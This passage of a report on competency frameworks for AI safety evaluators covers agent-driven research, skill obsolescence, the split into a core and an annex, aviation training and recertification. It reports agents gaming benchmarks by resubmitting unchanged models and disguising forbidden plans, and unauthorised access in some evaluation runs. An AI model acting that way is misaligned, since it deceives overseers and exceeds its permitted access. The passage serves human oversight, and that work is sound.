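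$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model whose score rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of these fractions across benchmarks, so a method that closed 90 percent of one gap and none of another would score zero. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

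The agents' best methods reduced all ten failings. The gains held up on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failings. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Running five agents for 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each, cost roughly $960, not counting the chips for training, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

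The comparison between the agents and the researchers was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't test or improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, while six researchers closed 20 percent on average. Those figures compare the agents' best attempt with the average human one. The agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best human idea.

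The agents also did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own direction as in 30 runs that began from a researcher's idea. But people had chosen the ten failings and the benchmarks, and a new or rare failing has no benchmark for agents to work towards. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, agents far outdid two human researchers at getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one, but the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

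### Which competencies gain and lose value

The skills losing value fastest are running well-specified experiments, writing routine code, and finding standard methods in the literature. Our evaluator's work is better protected because she spends much of it finding out things nobody has measured yet, but AI agents can already run many of her tests.

Checking what AI systems produce is becoming more valuable. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope that noise would raise its score. In others, it copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. The monitor ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, and nobody knows how many cases of cheating it missed. Someone who supervises such agents has to recognise when a score has risen only by chance.

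Reviewers also have far more to check than they can read. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work a week and passes about 50 to people. Choosing those transcripts well is probably a more important skill than reading them quickly.

Spot checks on single steps won't be enough either. Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, gives the example of an agent that gets each step of a 20-step task right 95 percent of the time. If errors are independent, it completes the task only 36 percent of the time. Reading whole trajectories, already one of the evaluator's competencies, should therefore matter more as agents take on longer tasks.

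People may continue to choose research problems for longer, but a framework shouldn't assume that they always will. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour. It then had its models suggest what to do next at each one. A judging model preferred the suggestion of the best November 2025 model to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and that of the best April 2026 model 64 percent of the time. This comparison favors the models because the researcher had chosen badly at these moments. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time.

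Novices have a harder problem, because people used to develop judgement by doing work that is now disappearing. Anthropic describes new staff as usually starting with tasks that someone else specified, later designing their own approach to a goal, and eventually deciding which problems deserve attention. If agents do the specified tasks, a novice like Elif may never learn first-hand what broken work looks like. MATS heard that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors do. Alenezi calls the claim that seniors adapt more readily a hypothesis, since controlled studies disagree. Whether or not the claim is true, labs will need new senior staff.

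A January 2026 experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin suggests that AI can hinder learning. They had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without. People who asked the assistant to explain things generally did better than those who let it write the code.

A lab can deliberately replace some of the lost practice. Elif could do one isolation check in five by hand. She could also read old trajectories whose outcomes the lab already knows, writing down her verdict on each before checking the outcome. This would give her as much feedback in a week as ordinary work does in a year or more. When an agent drafts a report, she could review it before Chloe does and then compare notes. All this takes up Chloe's time, and a busy lab will be tempted to skip it and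 hire only seniors, which works only until Chloe leaves.

### How fast technical skills have changed before

Economists have measured skill turnover in technical jobs for the years before language models. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, used 22.7 million online job ads from 2007 and 2019. They counted a skill as new if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2019 and had been absent, or at most a twentieth as frequent, in 2007. They counted a skill as old if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2007 and was absent, or at most a fifth as frequent, in 2019. They compared ads by the same employer for the same occupation in the same city, to avoid mistaking a change in who advertises for a change in the work.

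In 2019, 47 percent of ads for computing and mathematical jobs asked for at least one new skill, compared with less than 20 percent in fields such as education and law. About 16 percent of the computing ads from 2007 had listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019 (Adobe Flash is a typical example). For each occupation, Deming and Noray also added up how much the share of ads mentioning each skill had changed:

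$$\text{SkillChange} = \sum_{s} \left| \text{share}_{s,2019} - \text{share}_{s,2007} \right|$$

If one skill went from appearing in 10 percent of an occupation's ads to 40 percent, and another fell from 20 to 5 percent, the changes would add 0.30 and 0.15 to the occupation's total. The average total was about 3.

Fast-changing work pays well at first, but the advantage shrinks. Graduates in computer science and engineering earned about 45 percent more than graduates in other subjects early in their careers, and 33 percent more by age 50. In Deming and Noray's model, a worker's earnings in year t are proportional to

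$$\bigl(H + (t-1)a\bigr)(1-\Delta)^{t-1}$$

where H is what she learned before starting, a is what she learns each year, and Δ is the share of tasks that are new each year. With H = 10 and a = 2, someone in a job where 2 percent of tasks change each year goes from 10 in her first year to about 15 in her fourth. If 20 percent change, she falls to about 8 in spite of learning just as much. Deming and Noray accept that other things, such as different career ladders, also explain part of the pattern in earnings.

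Two of Deming and Noray's findings matter for anyone who manages evaluators. Ads for technical jobs were just as likely to require a new skill when they asked for twelve years' experience as when they asked for none, so experienced workers need to update their skills as much as beginners do. People with higher aptitude scores were more likely to start in science and technology jobs but no more likely to be in them at 40. Their explanation is that fast learners gain more in fields where their learning accumulates. A lab may therefore lose its best people if it makes them relearn everything each year.

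### A slow core and a fast annex

The obsolescence term in that model also applies to a competency framework. If 20 percent of the task statements go out of date each year, the share that still holds after three years is

$$0.8^3 = 0.512$$

In that case, half of the role will have changed by the time a three-year certificate expires. To keep more than 80 percent of the role unchanged over the certificate's term, it could last no longer than a year.

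The figure of 20 percent a year is an assumption. At that rate, only 7 percent of the skills used in 2007 would still have been in use in 2019, yet 84 percent of computing job ads from 2007 listed no skills that were obsolete by 2019 under Deming and Noray's strict definition. Frontier safety work almost certainly changes faster than computing did then, but nobody seems to have measured how much faster. A lab can measure its own rate by counting how many statements it had to rewrite or drop in the past year.

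Statements also don't all age at the same speed. Suppose half of them never change, while 40 percent of the rest go out of date each year. The framework still loses 20 percent in the first year, but after three years 61 percent of it holds, and the half that holds best is easy to identify in advance. That is the reason to split a framework into a core of principles and responsibilities, which changes slowly, and an annex of tools and techniques, which changes often. For verifying isolation, the split might look like this:

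| | Core | Annex |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Before each run, the evaluator tests which systems the model can reach. She starts only if the result matches the test plan. | The routes to test, the current tools, known faults in suppliers' equipment |
| Owner | The head of evaluations | Ben, with Amara as his deputy |
| Who must approve a change | Evaluators, a security engineer and someone who relies on their reports | One colleague |
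| Expiry | Three years after the last review | Six months after the last review |
| Version | The 2 in "version 2.4" | The 4 in "version 2.4" |

The NICE framework for cybersecurity jobs already works somewhat like this. Its 2020 revision moved the long lists of tasks, knowledge and skills out of the main document, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology now publishes them separately with version numbers.

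A lab can use version numbers to decide who needs more practice or reassessment after a change. If Elif passed under version 2.4 and Ben issues 2.5 with one new route to test, she practises that route. If the core changes, Ben issues version 3.0 and the lab reassesses everyone on what changed. The framework's owner should be a named person, because committee members can each assume that somebody else has noticed a problem.

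An expiry date forces someone to look at an entry that would otherwise go unreviewed for years. When an annex entry expires, examiners should stop testing it until Ben confirms or replaces it. The core needs a different rule, because evaluators must keep checking isolation even if the head of evaluations forgets a deadline. If the core expires, its precautions stay in force, but the lab grants no new permissions until someone has reviewed it.

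Precautions and responsibilities belong in the core, but theories about models mostly don't, because they can change quickly. In July 2026, a lab might have included a principle about what a model's written reasoning reveals about its beliefs. By September, Anthropic had withdrawn its own conclusions on that subject. A precaution such as "Compare the model's explanation with what it did" would still have applied.

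### Fixed reviews and triggers

A lab that reviews its framework every January can plan for the work, but it may be slow to act on what it learns. If it discovered in July 2026 that a supplier's test environments could reach the internet, it would wait six months to change its standard. It could instead review entries whenever an event such as this discovery affects them.

An incident is the clearest reason to update the annex. After its cyber incidents, Anthropic added evaluations to its pre-release testing that target the same behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no solution within the permitted scope. Evaluators then have to know how to build such a test and interpret the results, so the annex should change along with the test suite. A change in law is another reason, and the easiest to anticipate, because a law's first deadline usually comes months after it passes.

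New model capabilities are harder to handle. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that models reach top scores within months on evaluations that their designers expected to stay hard for years. A manageable rule is to review the annex when a model passes a test that every earlier model failed, or scores so well on a test that the results no longer distinguish one model from the next. Reviewing it after every release would be too frequent, because if twelve developers each released four models a year, the owner would have a review almost every week.

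Triggers miss gradual change. Claude's share of the work at Anthropic grew from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, but there was probably no single day when anyone had a reason to rewrite a job description. The lab therefore needs triggers for the annex, with the six-month expiry as a backstop, and a yearly review of whether the core still describes the job.

### Evidence-based training in aviation

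Airlines have gone furthest in using records of ordinary work to decide what people should practise. For decades, their pilots regularly went back to simulators to practise much the same emergencies, many of them drawn from accidents involving early jets. In 2013 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, published a manual on an alternative called evidence-based training.

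For each generation of aircraft, analysts use accident reports, recordings of routine flights, cockpit observers' notes and earlier training results to work out which threats crews meet and which competencies they are weak in. From this they decide whether pilots should practise each topic in every session, every year or every three years. A session begins with a realistic flight, during which an instructor assesses the crew. The pilots then practise particular manoeuvres and fly further scenarios that exercise their weaker competencies. The airline adds the instructors' grades to its data and uses them to revise the next syllabus.

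Training for abandoned landings is an example of what this can change. Pilots traditionally practised abandoning a landing close to the ground with a failed engine. On real flights, they more often have to do it with every engine working and at a height they didn't expect. Crews sometimes handle that badly because they rarely rehearse it.

To copy this, labs would have to share several kinds of data without naming the people involved:

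- the number of evaluation runs in each type of environment
- every open connection, how long it had been open, and how somebody found it
- the time between the first sign of trouble and the moment someone stopped the run
- near misses
- the share of planted faults of each kind that evaluators found.

They would have to pool the data because serious events are rare. Anthropic's review found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If every lab had that rate and the events were independent, a lab with 10,000 runs would have about a 35 percent chance of seeing at least one. Twelve such labs together would have a more than 99 percent chance. The real events weren't independent, since several labs used the same supplier, so the pooled data would contain less information than this suggests. Pooling might also have exposed the shared supplier sooner.

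Labs can publish operational data, as Anthropic did in September when it disclosed that its monitor had blocked about one in 47,000 of the decisions its agents made in August. But that figure covers agents and monitors, and trainers would also need to know what people missed. Labs have legal and commercial reasons not to disclose this. American aviation reduced a similar reluctance by having NASA collect pilots' reports of their own mistakes and remove the names, while the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report. An outside institute could collect and anonymize reports from labs in the same way.

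Speed is the bigger obstacle. An airliner flies for decades, so data collected over several years are still useful when the analysis is finished, but an evaluator's environment may have changed by then. Pooled data would probably help labs most with problems that recur in new equipment, such as connections through a supplier.

### How skills fade and how to renew a certificate

People forget how to do things even when the work stays the same. A 1998 review of skill decay research by Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that after more than a year without practice, the average person did worse than about 92 percent of people had done before the break. Performance declined more on mental tasks than on physical ones, and accuracy declined more than speed. This makes skill decay a particular concern for evaluators, whose work is almost entirely mental and depends on accuracy.

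Working alongside automation may also weaken skills. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested sixteen airline pilots in a simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots could still control the aircraft fairly well, but they had trouble keeping track of their position and noticing failed instruments. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share in which doctors found a growth of the relevant type fell from 28 percent before AI was introduced to 22 percent afterwards. The study compared two periods and wasn't randomised, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Still, an evaluator who always has an agent check for open connections may well get worse at finding them herself.

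Frequent practice seems to help. Robert Anderson and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned hospital staff to short resuscitation practice sessions every one, three, six or twelve months. A year later, 58 percent of the monthly group performed excellently, compared with 26 percent of the three-month group, 21 percent of the six-month group and 15 percent of the yearly group. But only 26 people completed the monthly schedule, compared with at least 46 in each of the other groups, and those who did may have been the most motivated.

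A certifier can use any of four methods to check that a certificate holder is still competent. The table roughly estimates the working time each method would take for one evaluator over three years, counting everyone involved.

| Method | Arrangement | Hours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-examination | Four one-hour tasks at the end, with two examiners | 12, plus writing new tasks | Finds a faded skill up to three years late |
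| Logged hours | She records her runs and someone checks the record | 3 | Does not test how well she works |
| Continuous small assessments | One planted connection every three months | 24 | Covers one skill at a time |
| Recent supervised practice | One supervised run every six months | 30 | Depends on the supervisor's judgement |

Logged hours are easy to accumulate, and years of experience barely predict performance, so both are poor evidence of skill. Logged hours are better evidence that a skill has gone unused. A private pilot who hasn't made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days may not carry passengers, and the evaluator's permission in the entrustment scheme lapses after three months for the same reason.

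Re-examination gives the same evidence as the original exam but comes too rarely for work that changes every few months. Studies of American doctors also found little benefit to patients from compulsory renewal. In 2016, American anaesthetists replaced the exam they took every ten years with 30 short questions every quarter. This spreads out the effort and teaches people something, but it still mostly tests knowledge.

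Planted connections test the work itself. If an evaluator's success rate has fallen to 70 percent, she has about a 76 percent chance of missing at least one of four in a year. As in the entrustment scheme, one miss should lead to a few more tests, not the loss of her certificate. Supervised practice is the most expensive option because it uses senior people, so it is best kept for someone returning after a gap or moving to a new type of environment. For most evaluators, it would be enough to plant a connection each quarter, stage one incident a year, and have certificates lapse automatically after three months without a run. The staged incident is needed because planted connections don't show whether an evaluator would stop a run.

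### Comparing people assessed under different versions

Constant revision makes exam results hard to compare, a problem that testing specialists take seriously. If Elif passed under version 2.4 and another evaluator passes under 3.1, an employer can't tell which of them did better. A lab can't tell whether this year's trainees are stronger than last year's or had an easier exam.

Exam scores can become weaker evidence of skill even if the exam stays the same. A high score on Anthropic's take-home test for engineers was good evidence of skill in early 2024, but much weaker evidence once Claude could match it. Comparing two candidates who got the same score a year apart would therefore have been misleading.

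It is better to carry a few tasks over from each version of the exam to the next. Anthropic does this with its models, giving every new one the same program to speed up. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic warns that the multiples mean little, since they depend on how slow the original program was, but the comparison between models holds. If a new cohort of people does as well as the old one on the shared tasks but worse on the exam as a whole, the new tasks are probably harder.

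This works less well in a small field. Suppose there are two cohorts of 20 people, each person does the same four shared tasks, and the success rate rises from 70 percent in the first cohort to 80 percent in the second. Even if all 80 results in each cohort were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 7 points, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. The shared tasks are also the most likely to leak, and they have to come from the core, so they can't test whether people have kept up with the annex.

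The objection therefore holds for rankings and long-term trends, which a lab with five evaluators can't measure well anyway. It matters less for deciding who may run a test, because that depends on whether each person meets the current version of the framework. If a lab must compare two people directly, for instance to choose a team leader, it can give them both the current tasks in the same week.
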